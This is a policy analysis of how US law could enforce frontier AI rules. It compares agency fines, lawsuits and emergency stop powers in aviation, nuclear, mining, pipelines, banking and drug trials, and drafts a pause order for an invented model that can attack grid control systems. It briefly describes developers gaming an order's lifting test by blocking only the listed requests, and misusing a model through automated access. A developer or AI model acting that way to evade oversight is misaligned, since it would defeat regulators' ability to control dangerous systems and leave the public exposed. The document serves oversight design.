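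If a catastrophic risk were imminent, the court could fast-track the lawsuit, or the agency could impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic does not propose how long that period should be. If it were two weeks, a judge would have to decide a technical case in less time than either court took to issue its first ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

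Anthropic says lawmakers can mix its safeguards, but requiring the agency to sue first adds little if they also adopt its closed list of four violations. The list already prevents the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk. If an evaluation were missing, a judge would only check whether a document exists. The agency could do that just as well, and a court could correct any mistake afterwards. The case for requiring a lawsuit is much stronger if Congress drops the list and lets officials judge how dangerous a model is.

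Another of Anthropic's safeguards, which would require the agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, might do more to prevent favoritism. A developer could challenge an order by showing that a rival was still selling a similar model that lacked the same evaluation.

### When a fine needs a jury

The US Constitution prevents Congress from simply copying the EU's fines. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", and the Supreme Court applied it to agency penalties in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after an in-house proceeding. The Court reasoned that a civil penalty is meant to punish, and that historically only courts with juries imposed such punishments. Securities fraud also closely resembles common-law fraud. The Court has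 long made an exception for "public rights", which include immigration and tax collection, but held that it did not cover Jarkesy's case.

Two years later the Court explained what agencies can still do. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies over their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the companies paid and then appealed, arguing that the agency had denied them a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, but two others upheld the fines against Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one.

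The Supreme Court upheld the procedure because an FCC fine isn't binding. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins, and the jury in that trial considers the evidence afresh. Until then, the FCC cannot collect the money, charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The justices treated the fines as statements of the agency's views, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties from people's wages.

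For an AI law, the safest penalty clause is the one in the July FRONTIER Act, which requires the government to sue for every fine. Congress could also copy the FCC and let the Under Secretary issue a non-binding penalty notice. In the biology case, a notice would put the regulator's account on record within weeks, and a developer worried about its reputation might pay. But the Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay now that they know they can. The statute would also have to prevent the regulator from holding an unpaid notice against a developer seeking approval for its next model. That restriction would remove much of the regulator's leverage.

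Congress could instead let the developer choose between an agency hearing and a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service thinks the AT&T decision gives this idea some support, because a company that chooses the agency voluntarily gives up its right to a jury. A developer might prefer a hearing because it is cheaper and quicker, but the regulator could not require one.

Some agency fines may be lawful without a jury trial. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to impose workplace-safety fines without a jury, and in *Jarkesy* it explained that those safety rules were unlike anything in the common law. A duty to run a biology evaluation also has no common-law equivalent, but lying about the results looks a lot like common-law fraud. If Congress let the regulator impose binding fines for both violations, the first developers fined would have good reason to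 spend years arguing about which fines needed a jury.

The *Jarkesy* decision is about penalties, and courts have traditionally issued injunctions without juries. Congress could therefore probably let a regulator order a developer to run the missing evaluation and stop sales until it is done, and require the regulator to sue only for the fine. That would give the United States the fastest part of the EU's system with much less constitutional risk.

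### Expertise, independence and political misuse

An agency can have its own specialists decide whether an evaluation was adequate. If the government sues for a fine, a jury decides whether the developer broke the law and the judge sets the amount, as the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987). Each side would hire experts to explain virus-growing instructions to jurors with no training in biology. This is a serious problem if the developer ran an evaluation that the regulator considers too weak, but a minor one if the evaluation is missing, because the jurors then only have to decide whether it took place.

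Courts are more independent than agencies. An agency's leaders may decide both whom to investigate and whether that company is guilty, while federal judges serve for life and the president cannot dismiss them. In Anthropic's California case, officials wrote their only justification after they had taken two of the three actions it was meant to support. If the law had required them to sue first, they would have had to present their reasons and evidence before they could do any damage.

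Requiring a lawsuit does less to prevent selective enforcement. The Attorney General also answers to the president, and could sue a company that criticized the administration while ignoring one that supported it. Even without favoritism, the Justice Department might decline a case because it has other priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let the regulator sue through its own lawyers instead, though they would still work for the same president. State attorneys general are a useful backup, but most are elected, and suing a famous AI company could help their campaigns.

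The European Commission faces political pressure from abroad because it negotiates trade with the United States while fining American companies. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

An agency order seems better when a developer hasn't run a required evaluation. The facts are simple, so officials have little room to abuse the power, and the developer can end the suspension by running the test. Disputes about the quality of an evaluation leave officials much more discretion, so a court order is probably worth the extra weeks in those cases.

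### Settlements and consent decrees

Most cases would probably end in a settlement under either system, because the developer wants to keep selling its model and the regulator usually wants the evaluation more than a verdict. Only about one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial.

In the EU, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. The Commission has long used a similar procedure in competition cases, where it doesn't have to formally find that the company broke the law. Christoph thinks the first agreements will set expectations, because if the office accepts vague assurances, providers will conclude that it wants to avoid a fight.

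In the United States, the usual equivalent is a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and turns into a court order. A company that breaks it can be held in contempt of court. In the biology case, the developer might agree to block questions about pathogens immediately, let an evaluator chosen by the regulator test the model within 30 days, and tell the regulator before its next three releases. The decree could also set a daily payment for missing the deadline, to avoid a later dispute over the amount. The regulator would have its evaluation by early summer, perhaps years before a trial, and promises about future models that a judge might not have ordered.

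The disadvantage of settling is that companies usually admit nothing and the judge doesn't decide what the law requires. If two developers disagreed with the regulator about what counts as an adequate biology evaluation, a settlement with one would not resolve the question for the other. Officials could also accept lenient terms from a company they favored. Judges review proposed decrees for fairness but tend to defer to the government. In antitrust cases, Congress requires the Justice Department to publish a proposed decree and invite comments before a judge approves it. The same rule for AI would clearly improve on the process used in June 2026, when the Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated in private.

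A decree also has to be monitored. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the company's controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. The commission announced an investigation only after newspapers reported the story in March 2018. An AI regulator that relied entirely on an assessor paid by the developer could miss a similar violation, so a decree should let government staff test the model themselves.

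## How other safety regulators stop dangerous activity at once

In the invented case of the missing biology evaluation, even the faster route produced no binding order until April 26, eight weeks after the developer began selling the model. That would be far too slow if someone were using the model to make a pathogen in March. Congress has given the regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, mines, pipelines and banks the power to stop an activity first and argue about it afterwards, but for ordinary workplaces it left the decision to a judge.

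The table compares these powers. Aviation has two rows because the FAA has one emergency power over the certificates that license pilots, airlines and manufacturers, and a broader one that can cover a whole industry.

| Power | Trigger | Who orders the stop | Hearing first? | How long it lasts | Deadline to challenge | Deadline to decide | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certificates (49 U.S.C. 44709) | Emergency in which air safety requires immediate effect | FAA Administrator | No | No fixed limit | 48 hours to contest the emergency; 10 days to appeal the order | 5 days on the emergency; 60 days on the appeal | NTSB, then a court |
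| Aviation, general (49 U.S.C. 46105) | Air-safety emergency that requires immediate action | FAA Administrator | No | No fixed limit | 60 days | None | Federal appeals court |
| Nuclear power (10 CFR 2.202) | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation is wilful | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | No | Until further order | 20 days, unless the order sets another date | None; staff reply within 5 days | NRC licensing board, then the commissioners |
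| Mines (Mine Act section 107) | Imminent danger | Federal inspector | No | Until the danger ends or a reviewer cancels the order | 30 days | None | Independent review commission, then a court |
| Pipelines (49 U.S.C. 60117) | Imminent hazard | Secretary of Transportation | No | Lapses 30 days after a petition unless decided or reaffirmed | None | 30 days, extendable by reaffirming the hazard | Transportation Department, then a court |
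| Banks (12 U.S.C. 1818(c)) | Likely insolvency, serious losses or harm to depositors before the ordinary case ends | The bank's federal regulator | No, but it must serve charges | Until the ordinary case ends | 10 days | None | Federal district court |
| Workplaces (OSHA section 13) | Death or serious harm likely before ordinary enforcement could prevent it | Federal district court | Usually | 5 days at most if the employer had no notice | None | None | The same court, then an appeals court |

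### What counts as an emergency

Mine inspectors have the most direct power. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine except those dealing with the danger. The inspector describes the hazard in writing, and the area stays closed until an inspector finds that the danger has passed. Neither the review commission nor a court may suspend the order while it considers a challenge.

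The pipeline law in the U.S. Code requires the Transportation Secretary to deliberate more before acting. The Secretary may impose only the restrictions needed to remove the hazard, and must first consider the effects on public safety, the economy and service to customers. The order must also explain why the department's milder powers would not be enough.

Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative* section, a pipeline hazard is imminent if there is a substantial likelihood that death, serious injury or major damage may occur before a formal proceeding could finish. This definition could be useful for AI because it depends on how long the ordinary procedure takes. If a model had a 1 percent chance each month of contributing to a catastrophe and an ordinary lawsuit took 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe before the lawsuit ended would be about 26 percent, though few people would call the monthly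 risk imminent in everyday speech.

Bank regulators apply a similar test to financial risks. The banking statute, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, lets a regulator issue a temporary order if a bank's practices are likely to cause insolvency or serious losses before the regulator can finish its case. The order can stop one activity or limit the bank's growth without closing the bank. The growth limit resembles the SAFE draft's proposed limit on how fast a developer's models improve.

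The nuclear rule is broader. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make an order effective immediately because a violation was wilful, even if it poses no immediate danger. This is presumably because a regulator can't rely on the promises of someone who broke the rules on purpose.

Workplace inspectors have the least power. OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* requires an inspector who finds such a danger to warn workers and the employer immediately, and to recommend that the Labor Secretary seek a court order. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses, a worker at risk can ask a judge to compel the Secretary to seek one. Railway workers have a similar right. An AI law could give this right to a developer's employees, since failing to use an emergency power is as much of a problem as using it too freely.

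### The grounding of the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, in the first of the two MAX crashes. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the MCAS software activated wrongly, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency evidently thought the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing expected the rewrite to take.

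The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, happened on March 10, 2019. China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union followed on March 12. That evening, the FAA's acting head said the agency's review had found no basis for a grounding. He grounded the MAX on March 13, hours after Canada did. The FAA cited new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data, which showed similarities between the two flights.

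The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under its general emergency power, which suits a danger that many airlines share. The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* lets the Administrator issue emergency orders without notice. The FAA must then begin a proceeding immediately, but the section sets no deadline for finishing it. The MAX order also had no end date, though it let airlines apply for special permission to move empty planes. Boeing publicly supported the grounding, so the FAA didn't have to defend it against the manufacturer.

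The grounding lasted 616 days. FAA pilots flight-tested the revised software in the summer of 2020, and in August the agency published its proposed conditions for public comment. It lifted the order on November 18, 2020. Before flying passengers, airlines had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and retrain their pilots. The FAA also decided to inspect each new MAX itself before certifying it, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing. American Airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX on December 29. Boeing had estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion.

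The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash but 135 days after the first. It could legally have acted sooner, because the statute requires only that the Administrator believe there is an emergency. It waited even though it had a numerical estimate of the risk. An AI regulator would probably have a much less certain estimate and face a company insisting that a fix was nearly ready, so it could easily make the same mistake.

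Most of the 616 days went into finding and checking a repair. A faster appeal would not have shortened that work, since Boeing accepted the need for it. An official can order a stop in an afternoon, but deciding what would make the activity safe again may take many months.

### Air Trek's eleven months on the ground

Air Trek, an air ambulance company in Punta Gorda, Florida, fought the FAA's order against it. The FAA suspended the company's certificate on May 24, 2008, and replaced the suspension with a revocation on June 10. Air Trek had operated for 30 years without a violation, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate "Short on Proof"* (2009), a press release that quotes the company's lawyer.

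The FAA made 38 factual allegations and accused Air Trek of 14 violations. By the fourth day of a nine-day hearing, it had withdrawn most of both. AIN's *NTSB Judge Reinstates Air Trek's Certificate* (2008) reported that in October the law judge found only two violations related to flight operations. Pilots at a base in Virginia had not followed the company's procedures for reporting mechanical problems and for calculating weight and balance. Air Trek had closed that base more than a year before the revocation, and the judge found that its managers had not directed, caused or permitted the violations.

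The judge reduced the revocation to an indefinite suspension, which would end when Air Trek satisfied the FAA that it could operate safely. The FAA appealed, but on April 22, 2009, the full NTSB upheld the judge's decision and called the agency's brief "long on argument and short on proof." By then, the company had been grounded for 333 days. It still couldn't fly, because the FAA had not scheduled the demonstration that would end the suspension.

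The statute normally requires a final decision within 60 days of an appeal. A certificate holder can waive that limit to gain time to prepare, and Air Trek may have done so. After an emergency pause, a developer would likewise have to choose between a quick decision with little time to answer the evidence and a full defense prepared while its model stayed off sale. At $20 million a day, a 333-day pause would cost the developer in the earlier example about $6.7 billion.

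Air Trek's lawyer said the company had lost millions of dollars in revenue and planned to ask the government to reimburse its legal fees. Those fees were a small part of the harm. A better order could also have reduced the delay after the ruling. If the FAA had been required to test the company within, say, two weeks of losing the appeal, Air Trek would at least have known when it could try to reopen.

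### Quick reviews and thorough reviews

The target of a stop can challenge it under every power in the table, but the reviewers don't all examine the same thing. In aviation, someone who receives an emergency certificate order has 48 hours to contest whether there is an emergency, and the NTSB must rule within five days of the request, according to the U.S. Code. A separate appeal against the order can come later. NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* gives the deadline as 10 days after the FAA serves the order and tells holders to surrender their certificates in the meantime.

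Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after a long dispute over the FAA's treatment of Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot. None of the first 24 people who used the review got their orders suspended, according to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*. They failed mainly because the law judge had to assume the FAA's allegations were true and consider only whether they would justify an emergency. The NTSB kept that assumption when it revised its rules in 2012, according to the business aviation group NBAA (2012).

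This makes a five-day decision possible, because nobody has to call witnesses. But it would not have helped Air Trek, whose main objection was that the allegations were wrong, nor would it help an AI developer that denied its model could give working instructions for making a pathogen. A judge who had to assume the model could do this would almost certainly uphold the pause.

A full hearing can still be quick in a simpler case. A law judge overturned the FAA's emergency revocation of a New York charter-company owner's certificates in less than five weeks, according to AIN's *NTSB overturns FAA certificate revocation* (2007). The FAA had accused him of making false entries in maintenance logs. A reviewer can check logs against other records fairly quickly, but might need much longer to assess how a model would behave when strangers use it.

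The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its judges consider some evidence at the emergency stage. Under its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the person challenging an order must first produce evidence against it, but NRC staff must ultimately persuade the judges that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That is roughly the standard police must meet to make an arrest, so the staff can act before they have a complete case.

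Joseph Shea, a vice president at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, used this procedure after the NRC banned him from nuclear work for five years. The order of August 24, 2020, accused him of deliberately dismissing an employee for raising concerns about the working environment. He challenged it on September 22. Six weeks later, two of the three judges on the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board found too little evidence that he had known the dismissal was illegal (*Memorandum and Order*, 2020). The company's lawyers and an internal review board had supported the dismissal. The third judge objected that his colleagues were weighing evidence that belonged in the later, full hearing.

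Shea's victory did not lift the ban, because a ruling against an NRC emergency order has no effect until the commissioners act on it. In the NRC's related case against his employer, the licensing board rejected most of the charges in November 2021, and the staff then withdrew the rest along with a $606,942 penalty, according to the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*.

The mine law requires the reviewing commission to offer a hearing "forthwith" and speed up the case, but it sets no deadline. In FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company*, a case dating from 1990 about an order over diesel vehicles whose drivers couldn't see well, the commission ruled on October 31, 1991. Mine owners can often reopen sooner by removing the danger, so a slow appeal may matter less to them than to an AI company that didn't know how to fix its model.

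Reviewers also vary in their independence from the agency that issued the order. The NTSB and the mine commission are separate from it, and a bank can go directly to a federal judge. The NRC's judges work for the agency whose order they review, although Shea's case shows they will rule against its staff. Air Trek's case is better evidence for a separate reviewer, because the NTSB could make its decision final without asking the FAA. For AI, the official who ordered a pause should not have the last word on whether the evidence supported it, since admitting a mistake could end that official's career.

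### Orders that lapse

If a pipeline operator petitions for review of an order and the department hasn't decided within 30 days, the order lapses unless the Secretary finds in writing that the hazard still exists. Operators can petition at any time, according to Bracewell's *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool*, a law firm's summary of the rules. But an order that nobody challenges can continue indefinitely.

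Railways have a slightly stricter rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority*, the 30 days run from the date of the order, so an operator that files for review on day 20 could get a decision, or see the order expire, ten days later. The government can again keep the order in force by stating in writing that the emergency continues.

The official who wants the order can renew it, which weakens these limits, but they are still worth having because a written renewal makes the official look at the evidence again. Under the pipeline law, a renewal also lets the operator take the case to a federal judge before the department finishes its own review. The judge must give the case priority, and the order stays in force while the judge considers it.

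A 30-day renewal rule would have made the FAA reaffirm the MAX grounding about 20 times. That would have been easy at first and later put some useful pressure on the agency to explain the delay. An absolute limit of 30 days would have been dangerous, since Boeing was far from ready to fix the plane. Neither rule would have affected the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which lasted only 18 days. A short expiry keeps officials from forgetting an order, but it doesn't protect a company from a short order that was unjustified from the start.

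### The clinical hold

All these powers deal mainly with activity already under way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also stop a new drug from reaching its first patient. A company that wants to test a drug on people must send the FDA its plans and safety data, then wait 30 days. If the FDA sees an unreasonable and significant risk, it can impose a clinical hold, which delays the trial or suspends one already in progress. During a full hold, the company can't recruit new patients and must stop giving the drug to existing ones unless the FDA allows it for their safety.

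The FDA must explain a hold on a drug trial in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to reply, and the trial can't resume without the FDA's permission. A hold may be short if the problem is a missing document, or permanent if the drug is too dangerous.

The FDA can impose a hold if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, without having to prove that the drug is harmful. Banking law similarly lets a regulator order a bank to stop certain activities if its records are too incomplete to show its financial condition. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer from benefiting by skipping a test, because the missing test would itself be grounds for ordering the developer to stop.

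A hold on a drug trial is probably the closest parallel to stopping an AI release. A hold costs less than grounding aircraft because customers don't yet depend on the product, and it comes before anyone can copy the model's weights. But drug companies start trials with a few dozen people and expand them as evidence accumulates, while AI developers often release a model to millions of people on the same day. A hold would work better if developers also had to release their most capable models in stages, with time to examine the results of each.

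### Where the comparison with AI weakens

When the FAA grounded the MAX, it could compare two crashes and their flight records, and it had decades of accident investigations to help interpret them. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. If a regulator waited for similar evidence about a model that could help make a pathogen, the first attack would already have happened. To act earlier, it would have to rely on tests and near misses, and some of its pauses would turn out to be unnecessary.

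Other industries also have measurements that people broadly trust. In a US underground coal mine, nearly everyone must leave a working area when methane reaches 1.5 percent of the air, and the mine's own staff can take the same reading as the inspector. In the invented biology case, the model gave usable help on 12 of 200 questions, but there is no accepted standard for deciding whether that is enough to stop a release. Another laboratory that asked harder questions might get usable help on only 2 of 200. Until testers agree on methods, a developer can dispute the measurement as well as the decision.

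An AI model can be easier or harder to stop than an aircraft, depending on who holds its weights. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAX planes when the grounding began, and each had a registration number and a known owner. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is even easier to stop, as Anthropic showed in June when it switched off two models for all users. But no order can recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. Emergency powers over aircraft depend on the owner being able to withdraw the plane, so for open models regulators have to act before publication.

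There are also only about five frontier developers, so an AI regulator might order just one pause in several years. Under the 2000 aviation law, by contrast, the first 24 emergency petitions came within six months, which let the NTSB's judges apply the same rules many times. An AI regulator's officials would have little practice, its reviewers would have few earlier decisions to follow, and the first pause would look political if its target had recently quarrelled with the president. Customers could often switch to a rival's model within hours, which would limit the harm to the public, but the paused developer might lose them permanently.

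Some of this inexperience is avoidable. US nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise every two years, with government officials watching. An AI regulator could run a similar exercise on a model that a developer is about to retire. It could serve a practice order without warning, time how long the developer takes to cut off access, and check whether any copies are still running.

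## Writing an emergency pause order for an AI model

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a power over AI models much like the FAA's power over aircraft. The Secretary could order a developer to stop building, releasing or internally using a frontier model, and the order would bind the developer as soon as the developer received it. About 16 of the 74 pages in the U.S. House text deal with this power.

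Trahan's revision keeps a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. She was still negotiating with Obernolte in early December, so the definitions and deadlines in the July text could easily change. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the July bill, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face hack. Such rules could prevent some emergencies, whereas section 8 helps only after someone has noticed the danger.

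### What "imminent" means

The Secretary can act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office repeats the definition word for word.

Because this definition depends on when the risk exists rather than when the harm would happen, the word "imminent" excludes almost no catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model on sale today that might help someone attack a city in 2030 creates that chance now, so the risk is "present" and the Secretary could pause the model.

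A court might read the definition of "imminent" more narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for putting an irritant on the door handle of her husband's lover. The statute's definition seemed to cover this, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily say she had used a chemical weapon. A judge could likewise decide that a danger four years away isn't imminent, even if it meets the definition. A Secretary could not know in advance how a court would rule, and a cautious one might wait too long in a real emergency.

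The bill also leaves a gap in the Secretary's power to prevent theft. It lists a developer's "storage" of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but an order can restrict only development, deployment and internal use. If thieves were about to copy a model's weights from a badly protected server, the Secretary could forbid the developer to use the model until security improved, but could not order the developer to take the weights off the server. Adding "storage" to the activities an order can restrict would fix this.

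### Provisional and final orders

A full order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons, and sometimes a technical assessment as well. Preparing these could take weeks, so the July bill lets the Secretary issue a provisional order first.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding |
| Technical assessment | Not required | Required if the Secretary has published relevant methods |
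| When the Secretary can issue it | At any time | Only while a provisional order is in force |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally tell the developer about the problem and give the developer a chance to respond and fix it. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so a phone call in the morning and a deadline that afternoon might be enough. If even that would take too long, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance soon afterwards.

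A developer that fixes the problem during the phone call may never receive an order. This is usually the best outcome, but the Secretary then has nothing to send to Congress within three days. A Secretary who preferred private bargaining could settle every case at this stage. Congress could require a short report whenever a developer restricts a model after such a warning.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, or until seven days after the Secretary rules on the developer's request for a hearing, if that is sooner. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order on much the same activity only if the facts are materially different. This prevents the department from using repeated orders to pause a model for a year without making a finding.

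However, this limit and the rules for final orders could together leave the government unable to continue a pause. If officials finish their finding on day 46, the provisional order has lapsed, so the Secretary cannot issue a final one. The Secretary also cannot issue another provisional order, because the facts haven't changed. The model could go back on sale even though the evidence against it was as strong as before. Letting a judge grant one short extension would solve this problem without allowing endless provisional orders.

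The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must base each renewal on a finding about the facts at that time. A pause as long as the 616-day grounding of the 737 MAX would take a provisional order, a final order and six renewals.

### How much an order can cover

An order can be much narrower than a shutdown. It can apply only to certain users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could bar a developer from connecting its model to laboratory equipment until a filter for dangerous biology requests was working, without restricting anything else.

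Unlike the pipeline law, section 8 does not require the Secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work. The July bill reaches a similar result more slowly. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that isn't needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks for it to be lifted. But a developer that sells $20 million a day could lose $280 million in sales while it waits. It would be better to require the Secretary to explain in the order why a narrower one would not be enough.

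An order also covers any version of the model that the developer makes by changing its weights, for instance by training it further or merging it with another model. It also covers new models trained "in substantial part" on the paused model's outputs. Without these rules, a developer could make a trivial change, rename the model and keep selling it.

The same rules can also hinder a repair. The developer would probably fix a dangerous model by training it further, and the order would cover the fixed version as a modified model. The bill lets the Secretary make exceptions, so a well-written order would let engineers build and test a repaired version. The rule on outputs applies only to models developed after the order arrives. If the developer had used the paused model to train a smaller one a month before the order, the Secretary would have to name the smaller one separately.

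### Lifting and publishing an order

Every order, even a provisional one written quickly, must state the conditions for lifting it. It must also describe any known repair that would make the model safe enough, but the Secretary can pause a model even if nobody knows how to repair it.

These conditions are probably the hardest part of the order to write, because the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them. Suppose the pause ends when the model refuses 30 dangerous requests listed in the order. The developer could block those 30 in a day and leave thousands of similar ones working. The Secretary would have to lift the order, and would then need materially different facts to issue a new one. The failed repair might count as such a fact, but the developer would surely dispute that. A condition based on new tests that the developer hasn't seen would be much safer.

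A developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift an order. The Secretary must give written reasons for a refusal, but can quickly dismiss later requests that contain nothing new.

The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders or refusals to lift them. A restriction as short as the one on Anthropic in June 2026 could begin and end under a provisional order and might never become public, although four congressional committees would get a copy of the order and the preliminary basis for it within three days. Customers will notice that the model is gone anyway, so the bill could also require a public notice within a day, with a few sentences naming the model and the type of danger.

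### Preventing other federal restrictions

Under the July bill, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground, and no other law could authorize such an action unless it referred to section 8.

The clause would probably stop the crudest improvisation, but a determined administration could get around it by giving another reason. Lutnick could have said that the June letter was meant to keep American technology from foreign spies, not to prevent a catastrophe. The clause would then apply only if Anthropic could show that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. The clause would also create an odd incentive to describe a danger as less urgent, because doing so would give an administration some more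 freedom.

The clause could also be too strict in a fast-moving attack. If a model running in its developer's data centre were hacking into power stations, the FBI might want to cut the centre's network connection immediately. Read literally, the bill would make agents wait for the Secretary of Commerce to sign an order. Officials who have practised can have a provisional order ready in minutes, but an exception for the first few hours would be safer.

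### The emergency powers in SAFE and Lieu-Moran

The Lieu-Moran AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 includes measures ranging from throttling a system's computing power to shutting it down. Throttling works well when the harm depends on how much computing power the model gets. If a model needs 10 hours to break into a network, cutting its computing power by 90 percent would stretch the attack to about 100 hours and give defenders four days to respond. Throttling is nearly useless against a model that gives out instructions for making a pathogen, because one answer may be enough.

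The bill's trigger may be broader than FRONTIER's. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the bill as covering systems that the Homeland Security Department considers capable of "catastrophic harm". A model can be capable of great harm even while its developer keeps it secure, so officials would need to consider its safeguards as well as its abilities. If Congress passed both this bill and the July FRONTIER Act, it would also have to add a reference to section 8, because FRONTIER's exclusivity clause would otherwise probably prevent Homeland Security from using its power in the most urgent cases.

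In her office's statement accompanying the SAFE AI Act's November outline, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording is closer to what most people mean by "imminent" than FRONTIER's definition is, though a sponsor's description is not statutory text.

The pause power in the December 2 draft would take effect well before most of the draft's other measures, so the Commerce Secretary might at first have to judge a model without government evaluators inside the company or a federal standard to compare it with. The July FRONTIER Act has a milder form of this problem because Section 8 has no delayed starting date. It would apply from the day the bill became law, months before the department had to finish its rules for licensing assessors.

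Starting early still seems right. The June letter to Anthropic shows that an administration will act without a suitable law if it is worried enough, and a legal power that requires written reasons and time limits is better. But the early orders would be based on weaker evidence, so they should be as narrow as possible.

### An order for an invented model

Suppose a developer called Northfield sells a model called Heron. On March 2, an IVO reports that Heron, with its safeguards on, succeeded in 140 of 200 attempts to break into a copy of a control system used by 40 US electricity companies. Skilled testers without Heron failed every time. Northfield's logs show that three customers have begun trying the same attack on real companies. The control system's manufacturer expects to have a fix ready by April 10.

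The narrowest order would close the three accounts, but the attackers could open new ones within minutes. The widest would switch Heron off. The best order is between these and depends on how the attack works. Each successful attempt took about 3,000 exchanges with the model over two hours, which is practical only with software that sends requests automatically. When testers had to use Heron's public website by hand, all 60 of their attempts failed.

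It might seem enough to disable Heron's own tools for running code. But customers can write a program that takes commands from Heron's answers and runs them, so the order has to restrict automated access as a whole. In outline, it might contain:

1. **Developer and model.** The order applies to Northfield and to Heron, including modified versions. Northfield may build and test a repaired version on its own isolated computers.
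2. **Danger.** Heron can attack the control system without meaningful human oversight, and three customers are already trying to use it this way. A successful attack could destroy more than $1 billion of generators and other equipment.
3. **Basis.** The Secretary relies on the IVO's 200 attempts, the comparison with testers who lacked Heron, and Northfield's logs.
4. **Restriction.** Northfield may not give customers automated access to Heron, except for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and only while it keeps records of their use. The website may stay open if Northfield limits each verified person to 50 messages an hour.
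5. **Timeline.** Northfield must close the three accounts immediately and apply the other restrictions within six hours.
6. **Conditions for lifting.** The Secretary will lift the order when a repaired version fails in all of 300 attempts on tests that Northfield has not seen, or when all 40 companies have installed the manufacturer's repair.
7. **Corrective action.** Northfield can train Heron to refuse these attacks and add a monitor that stops them.

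Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend or restrict an activity but doesn't clearly allow an order to do something new. The fourth item therefore makes records a condition of continued access, which has nearly the same effect as ordering them directly. The message limit would make 3,000 exchanges take 60 hours instead of two. It applies to each person rather than each account because an attacker could otherwise use 30 accounts to finish in two hours.

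If automated access brings in 60 percent of Northfield's $20 million in daily sales, and checked customers account for half of those sales, the order would cost the company about $6 million a day. Over 45 days, it would cost $270 million, compared with $900 million for a complete shutdown.

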